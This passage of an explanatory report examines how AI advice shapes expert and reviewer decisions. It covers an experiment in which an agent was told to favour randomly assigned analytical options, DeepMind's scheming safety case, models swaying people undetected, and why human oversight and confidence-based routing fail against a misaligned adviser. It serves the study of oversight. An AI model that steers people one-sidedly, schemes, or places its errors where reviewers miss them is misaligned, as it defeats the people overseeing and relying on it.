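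Individual doctors can't easily keep such a tally while treating patients under time pressure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, since they can use monitoring tools to track a system across many patients. A hospital could compare the AI's recommendations with confirmed diagnoses, though these may take months to arrive. It would have some evidence sooner if doctors recorded their own judgement before seeing the advice. In the heart-sound study, anyone tracking how often first judgements conflicted with the AI would have noticed a sudden rise.

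## Expert analysts working with an AI agent that favours one option

In many professional decisions, competent people could reasonably choose either option, so an expert reviewing an AI's choice has no mistake to look for, unlike a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested whether experts still make such decisions themselves when they work with an AI agent, a program that can write and run code as well as give advice. The agent was Claude Code, a product of Anthropic, where Joren and Tamkin work and Herdağdelen belongs to the fellowship programme.

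The 50 participants were analysts trained in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They spent about an hour evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% increase in productivity. But the board did not define productivity, and it left several other choices to the analysts. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

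| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time between farms that enrolled and farms that did not | Compare farms' productivity levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
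| Recommendation | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

Each of the first four choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. Any of them could therefore move the estimate across the board's threshold. If the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, for example, yield per hectare might rise a good deal while yield per dollar hardly changes, so the service would look worthwhile on the first measure and wasteful on the second. Some of the choices also have a moral side, since weighting farms by production means that a gain for one large farm can outweigh losses for many small ones.

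For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, not alter the data, and switch if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants were not told about these instructions.

### Measuring influence without a right answer

Neither way of weighting farms is correct, so nobody can count how often the agent led people into error. But the coin flip creates two groups that received opposite advice, as in Landes and colleagues' first study, and any difference between their choices beyond chance must come from the agent. For any decision between options A and B:

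effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

The coin flip also means that analysts would agree with the agent 50% of the time by chance, even if one option is far more popular. Suppose 80% of analysts would count every farm equally whatever the agent said. Agents that favoured equal weighting would then match the choices of 80% of their users, and agents that favoured the alternative would match 20%, for an average of 50%.

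On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, which is equivalent to an effect of 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin flip made the agent favour the other option. In the remaining 28%, the participant would have chosen the same option regardless. The agent favoured that option in about half of those cases, which adds 14% to the 72% and gives 86%.

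Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, says that 86% of participants followed the agent's advice, but the figure is the share of decisions in which participants followed it. If each participant had an independent 86% chance of following the advice on each decision, only about 55% of participants would have followed it on all four.

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The 86% agreement rate therefore doesn't mean that people gave up their own opinion 86% of the time, because many had not yet formed one.

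Analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed it. This rate is close to the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments, although the analysts had data in front of them. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent opposed them than when it agreed, which implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed.

The 53-point effect is statistically clear, but its exact size is uncertain. Participants could have spoken first in at most 23% of the roughly 200 analytical decisions, and the coin flip would have made the agent disagree with them in about half of those. The switch rate may therefore come from only two dozen disagreements, which would give it a margin of error of about 20 points.

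The effects of 53 and 72 points are directly comparable because both measure how much the final choice depended on the coin. The agent had less influence on people who had already taken a side, but still a great deal. These people may have held firmer views on those questions to begin with, so making everyone state a preference first might not reduce the agent's influence by the same amount.

### From small choices to the recommendation

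The agent's preference on the final question had a much smaller effect. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). The estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to about 35 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues also examined whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. They estimated an effect of 23 points, but this was even less certain (p = 0.110).

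The analysts cannot be said to have kept control of the decision that mattered, because the agent influenced the choices that produced the estimate. By the time they reached the recommendation, they had that estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so there was less left to argue about.

The researchers also predicted each recommendation from the four earlier coin flips, ignoring everything the participant had done. They correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis, and a rule based on four coin flips can fit such a small set of recommendations partly by luck, so the 82% may be too high. Still, the result is what one would expect when four choices decide whether an estimate passes a threshold and the agent strongly influences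 all four.

This kind of influence is hard for a reviewer to see. A board member who read the final report would find a recommendation that followed from an estimate made with a respectable method. As Turner points out, an analysis can look sound even if its author hardly considered the judgement calls behind it.

The usual way of working with an agent may make this more likely. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people mostly decided what to do while Claude mostly decided how to do it. In the farming task, decisions about how to measure the benefit largely settled whether the service should continue, so this division of labour could leave important decisions to the agent even though it appears to leave them to people.

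### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance. Those who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

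The 15% figure doesn't prove that the other 85% were unaware of the agent's influence. The researchers had asked for a justification, and "the agent suggested it" is a poor justification for a statistical method. An analyst who was fully aware of the influence might still give only the reasons, much as someone who learned an argument from a textbook would repeat it without naming the textbook. Either way, someone reading the analysts' explanations would have had little chance of detecting the agent's influence.

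The ownership ratings are also ambiguous. Participants did choose the recommendation, and the agent's direct influence on it was uncertain, so calling it their own was not plainly false. But they could not have known that many of their earlier choices would have been different if the agent had been randomly assigned to favour the other option, because they never saw the advice it would have given. People who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem had the same difficulty imagining what they would have thought without it.

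People are bad at reporting such influences even when no AI is involved. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued a property after seeing a manipulated asking price. The price affected their valuations as much as it affected students', but they largely denied using it. The article also describes a study in which people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

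An organisation that wants to know how much an agent shapes its decisions therefore can't rely on asking the staff. It could use the researchers' method on low-stakes work, randomly varying which option the agent favours and checking how often the results change.

### When either option is reasonable

The agent in the study stated its arguments openly, and participants could have rejected them or asked for the other side. Some reactions still treated it as a manipulator, and 新智元 quotes the economist Alex Imas comparing the result to subliminal manipulation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with advisers that behaved quite differently and had a hidden aim of promoting worse options.

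Agreeing with the agent was not an error either. If two methods are equally good and a well-informed assistant argues honestly for one, using that one is a reasonable way to save time. The data cannot show whether participants accepted the agent's arguments or simply went along with it, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open. This distinction was the one that mattered in Landes and colleagues' studies.

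The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent (about three out of 50) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it (about six out of 11). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. However, the 11 people who worked without AI had chosen to do so and may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the agent.

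The main objection to the agent's conduct is that it argued for only one option. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, and participants often did not ask. An analyst who hears only the case for yield per hectare may never notice that the choice involves a judgement about what the cooperative is for. The farmers who lose the service would then have reason to complain that nobody had weighed the alternative that would have saved it, even if every step of the analysis was defensible.

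Expertise did not clearly protect people. Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably predict who followed the agent less, although with 50 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) seems to suggest that expertise does help. In that study, 20 professionals used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. The two findings are compatible because scrutiny that can reveal an invalid solution will not flag a valid method that favours one conclusion.

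### How far the result extends

Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They had told the agent to take a side, so an ordinary agent might be less one-sided and less influential. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject of farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. Someone who had studied farms for a decade would probably have had firmer views on how to measure productivity.

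The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Early results could have influenced the plan, but an effect of 72 points is too large for that to explain. The researchers are also connected to Anthropic, though the main finding does not make the product look good.

The study also had no comparison in which participants worked with a human colleague who had received the same instructions. A confident colleague who spoke first might have been just as influential. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, which also happens in meetings without any AI.

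A widely used agent could make analysts agree with one another more than a human colleague would, even if both had the same influence on each analyst. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four decisions, and that two teams use agents with the same preferences. If each team follows its agent 86% of the time, they will make the same choice on any one decision about 76% of the time:

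(0.86 × 0.86) + (0.14 × 0.14) = 0.76

They will then match on all four decisions about 33% of the time, compared with 6% if they worked alone. A board that commissioned two reports might take the match as independent confirmation, though much of the agreement would come from a shared adviser. The example assumes an uninstructed agent would be as persuasive as the one in the experiment, which nobody has shown. The researchers warn that this false consensus could also affect research on AI safety. In a report on a survey of 1,260 social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern that AI's analytical choices could shape what people believe about society and the economy.

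### Making the choices visible

The researchers suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough, since many users would probably change their minds anyway, given the 60% switch rate. Presenting both sides seems more promising because it directly addresses the agent's one-sidedness, but the experiment did not test a balanced agent.

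Turner recommends that analysts be able to explain how their conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent makes this easy. Four decisions with two options each give only 16 combinations, and an agent could run them all and report how many pass the board's threshold. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. If 15 of the 16 combinations support the service, the agent's preferences hardly matter. If only eight do, the data do not settle the question, and the board has to decide what it means by productivity. The weak point is the list of decisions, since an analyst who lets the agent draw it up may never see a choice that the agent left out.

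## How much protection human review gives against misaligned advice

The agent in the farming task was told to stay honest, and both options it might favour were defensible. Misaligned advice is more worrying because it serves aims that the people who receive it or are affected by it don't share. An adviser might give such advice because its developer trained it badly, someone tampered with it, or it has goals that nobody intended. Lawmakers and AI companies count on human reviewers to catch some of it.

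### Who relies on review

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but many of Vicente and Matute's participants copied an AI's mistakes even after noticing them.

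As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring tool it bought in 2026 without ever having to meet the requirement.

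Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or explain how to measure one. Technical standards may eventually fill this gap, since companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

AI companies also rely on review in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Part of its argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. DeepMind's tests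 suggested that Gemini was not that stealthy.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that DeepMind had not justified this reliance on oversight. The safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, what they had authority to approve or how quickly they could intervene. An AI can also work faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

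The reviewers also point to disasters that ordinary oversight failed to prevent. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. These cases show that an approved change can do enormous damage even when nobody conceals anything. Knight Capital's loss, however, falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm.

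DeepMind's safety case depended on human oversight but had little evidence of how well the people doing it perform, which such an argument needs. The review does not show that Gemini was dangerous. DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, and it was unclear to the reviewers whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research.

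Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that relying on human review without evidence that it works can make things worse. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight then makes flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt, and it shifts the blame for any harm from the officials who chose the algorithm to front-line staff with little power over it.

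One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green thinks that if people often need to override an algorithm, the government should fix it or stop using it.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general, since reviewers in several experiments had override gaps well above zero. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected without those rules. It is most plausible where officials treat having a reviewer as a substitute for testing the system.

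### When harmful advice is rare

The value of a reviewer depends partly on how often the advice is bad. Suppose an adviser makes 10,000 recommendations, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer overrides 40% of the harmful ones and 5% of the sound ones. This hypothetical reviewer is fairly good, since the gap between the two rates is 35 points, compared with 27 in Berger and colleagues' data.

harmful recommendations that pass = 10 × 0.60 = 6

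sound recommendations overridden = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Six of the ten harmful recommendations still go through, and only four of about 504 overrides prevent any harm. The same reviewer would look very different with a worse adviser:

| Harmful recommendations in 10,000 | Caught | Passed | Sound ones overridden | Share of overrides that prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 500 | 0.8% |
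| 100 | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 450 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 89% |

Many experiments resemble the last row. Half of the drone robot's advice was wrong, as were half of the recommendations given to the second group of physicians in the Lahore trial. Researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them, but a company would be unlikely to deploy an adviser that was wrong so often.

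In the first row, the reviewer rejects about 125 sound recommendations for every harmful one they stop. This review is worthwhile if the harmful recommendation would have caused a death and a needless override only causes a short delay, but not if the harm is modest and each needless override denies a patient an effective treatment.

The example is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer stays alert. Someone who handles 40 recommendations a day would see a harmful one about once every 25 working days. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. They also warn that reviewers lose skills as the system takes over more of the work. In 1983, Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a more capable machine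 leaves its operator less prepared to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues base their position on other people's studies, so their paper doesn't show how quickly reviewers' catch rate would fall. They also suggest that careless approvals could feed back into training. Developers often train models on human feedback, so a harmful action that a tired reviewer approved might count as an example of good behaviour.

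### Adding a second reviewer

One safeguard is to have a second person check. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control.

If a second reviewer also misses 60% of harmful recommendations, but for unrelated reasons, the two will both miss only 36%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Between these extremes:

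share that both miss = m² + φm(1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured such correlations on questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. The table applies these figures to the example with ten harmful recommendations, assuming that both reviewers are equally good and either can block a recommendation.

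| Second reviewer | Correlation | Harmful ones that pass | Sound ones overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0 | 500 |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 0 | 3.6 | 974 |
| As similar as a person and a model | 0.41 | 4.6 | 780 |
| As similar as two models | 0.60 | 5.0 | 689 |
| Makes identical mistakes | 1 | 6.0 | 500 |

If the two reviewers' mistakes are as correlated as those found between two models, the second reviewer stops only one more harmful recommendation, less than half the benefit of a reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's. The second reviewer also overrides about 190 additional sound recommendations.

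Two people could easily make similar mistakes if they had the same training, read the same persuasive explanation or had both picked up the system's biases. This makes Article 14's requirement that they check separately important, since a second reviewer who saw the first one's approval would have to resist its influence as well as the system's.

### Advice that is wrong where it matters

Most of the bad advice in the experiments was random or scripted by the researchers. A misaligned adviser might be right nearly all the time and wrong mainly where its aims conflict with its users'. For example, an assistant that favoured its maker's products could give excellent advice about everything except a contract its maker wanted.

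People who defer to reliable advisers would be badly exposed to misaligned advice. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time and an adviser 99.9% of the time. The adviser is then right in about 98% of their disagreements, by the formula for weighing two people's accuracy. A reviewer who knew only these averages would have good reason to give way every time, and so would catch none of the adviser's errors.

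An adviser's average accuracy doesn't show where its mistakes fall. If they are concentrated in a few important cases, the reviewer should trust the adviser less in those cases than its overall record would justify. Asking who would gain from a recommendation may help, but only if the reviewer has some idea of what the adviser might be aiming for.

Misaligned advice could also be well argued, as the agent's advice was in the farming task. Landes and colleagues' participants turned against a recommendation when the reasons given for it were absurd, but reviewers would not have that warning if the arguments were good. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

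In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, despite a warning. Reviewers would presumably find an undisclosed bias even harder to catch.

A little direct evidence about deceptive AI agents comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which included 64 test questions from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent may secretly pursue a harmful task alongside its assigned one. The majority answer of several people recruited online was right on 42% of these questions, compared with 58% for an AI model. With so few questions, both figures are uncertain by about 12 percentage points, and specialists might have done better. Shi and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because people were right where the model was wrong on a relatively large share of the questions about deception.

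None of these studies measures how often people catch harmful advice from an adviser that is usually sound and harmful only in rare, important cases. People would probably catch it less often than random errors, but not for every kind of harm. They generally seem harder to talk into hurting someone than out of it, so they might strongly resist openly cruel advice. They would not react the same way to advice whose harm is delayed or hidden in a technical choice.

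### The case for keeping a reviewer

Human reviewers can stop many gross errors. When Shi and colleagues showed people detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, the majority answer of three unassisted raters was correct for 89.7% of the plans. That is far higher than the 40% catch rate in the example, though it doesn't measure how many safe plans the same people would have rejected. Reviewers sometimes do well on the job too. Green cites an evaluation which found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-welfare algorithm's errors.

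A modest catch rate is also more useful if one catch leads to an investigation. If the reviewer in the example has an independent 40% chance of catching each of the ten harmful recommendations, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.6% (0.6 to the power of ten). An organisation that switched off the adviser after the first catch could prevent most of the later harm. But it would have to recognise the real catch among some 500 false alarms, and a reviewer who is fooled by an argument once may be fooled by it all ten times.

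Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that human review, besides catching errors, provides someone who can be held accountable and someone who understands the circumstances. They describe a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher may talk to the student, learn of an undiagnosed condition or of siblings who need care, and offer extra time or a different kind of assessment. An algorithm with only the grades could not do this, however accurate it was.

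The argument about accountability is weaker when the reviewer has no real power. A nurse with 20 seconds per case can be blamed for a mistake but could hardly have prevented it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Corrêa and colleagues support human oversight but think the AI Act only partly provides for it, since it doesn't cover, for example, how organisations should support their overseers or how long a person should oversee a system.

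Laboratory studies may also make reviewers look worse than they are. Nobody dies in a simulated strike, and a participant who approves a bad loan loses a few cents at most. Professionals have careers and consciences to protect, know their field, and can often ask a colleague or postpone a difficult decision. Participants given half an hour for an unfamiliar task lack most of these advantages.

Other differences between experiments and real review suggest that experiments overstate the protection. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and they may expect a trick. They usually work for an hour or two and see plenty of errors, while a real reviewer may have a backlog and go weeks without finding one. According to Green, London police who were supposed to check the matches from live facial recognition judged them correct at three times the true rate.

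It would therefore be a mistake to apply a percentage from the drone task to an air force, or one from the heart-sound study to a hospital. The finding that people struggle to tell which advice to reject is more likely to carry over, because it appears in experiments and in Angelova and colleagues' study of real bail decisions.

### Rewards for accuracy and the freedom to say "I don't know"

Reviewers might do better if they had more reason to be careful, or if they could admit they did not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could see an AI's answers, which were almost always wrong because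 the researchers had deliberately chosen a weak model and obscure questions.

In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, they declined 44% without the AI and 3% with it. In the next three experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. In the fourth experiment, with 843 people, a reminder of these stakes appeared before every question.

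| | Without AI, no payment | Without AI, payment | With AI, no payment | With AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

Payment helped people who had the AI, partly because they consulted it less often. But they still declined far fewer questions and gave fewer correct answers than people without it. Anyone who thought they had less than an even chance of being right should have declined. But in the third experiment, participants who could consult the AI and stood to lose money rated their confidence at an average of about 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without it. People with the AI mostly answered because they thought they knew the answer, which a reward for accuracy can't fully correct.

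The experiments show that AI advice can make people stop using the option to decline. They do not show whether that option is useful in itself, because everyone had it. They also cannot show whether payment made people better at telling good advice from bad, since there was almost no good advice to reject. The stakes were tiny and not moral, so a doctor or a judge might respond more strongly.

A reviewer's "I don't know" amounts to approval if the recommendation goes ahead anyway. The answer helps only if it leads to useful action, such as referral to a specialist who has time to investigate. With that option, the reviewer no longer has to choose between trusting the system and overruling it on a hunch.

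### Dividing decisions between people and AI

Another approach is to combine human and AI judgements so that each corrects the other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat that standard when the people were better than the AI and fall short of it when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since then, so cases where the AI is better are probably more common now.

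Two studies from 2026 used newer models and tasks closer to AI oversight. Xu and colleagues tried routing, which means choosing between the human and the AI answer for each question. They based the choice on confidence, for instance by using the human answer when the model was unsure. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination 69.3%. On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so perfect routing could have gained nearly nine points instead of 0.4. Routing by confidence gained so little because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

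Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Groups of three people answered 62.5% correctly and the AI 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes, so a perfect choice between them on each question would have reached 78%. None of the methods tested for choosing between the group and the AI came close to that. Across 260 setups, even when the researchers picked the best method for each one after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

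The study also tested two kinds of AI help: offering three candidate answers with reasons, and splitting the question into parts and filling in most of the answers. Neither changed overall accuracy by more than about two points, but both changed which questions people got right.

| | Unassisted | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the AI was wrong, three candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
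| Right where the AI was wrong, question split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With the AI's help, people became more accurate where it was right and less accurate where it was wrong, so their judgements moved closer to those of the system they were supposed to check. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed these changes. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the changes.

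Routing by confidence is particularly unsuited to misaligned advice. An honest adviser may be unsure where it is likely to be wrong, but a misaligned one may be confident in the recommendations that need checking. Routing by what is at stake avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the adviser's own assessment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes matching human checks to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of an AI agent's actions, since people cannot approve every one.

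Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 recommendations in the example concern irreversible decisions, and that these include eight of the ten harmful ones. A reviewer who checked only those 500 could spend 20 times as long on each. If that doubled the catch rate to 80%, between three and four harmful recommendations would pass instead of six. At the same false override rate, needless overrides would fall from 500 to about 25. But knowing which decisions belong in the 500 is difficult. In the farming task, choices of method that looked routine largely determined the recommendation.

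The same document proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a good record is weak evidence about rare ones. If one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 40% of those, they still have a 5% chance of catching none in about 7,500 recommendations. An adviser that behaves well on routine cases could therefore be given more freedom before anyone has seen how it behaves on the important ones.

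Changing the reviewer's task, such as by adding nudges or having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, might also help, though there is little evidence that it does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest pausing deliberately at important points, rotating reviewers to keep them attentive, and having them practice without the AI to preserve their skills.

Green would put the burden on the organisation instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Testing reviewers with planted errors could provide some of that evidence, but the errors would have to be rare and well argued for the results to show much about misaligned advice, and an agency can only plant the kinds of error it has thought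 of.
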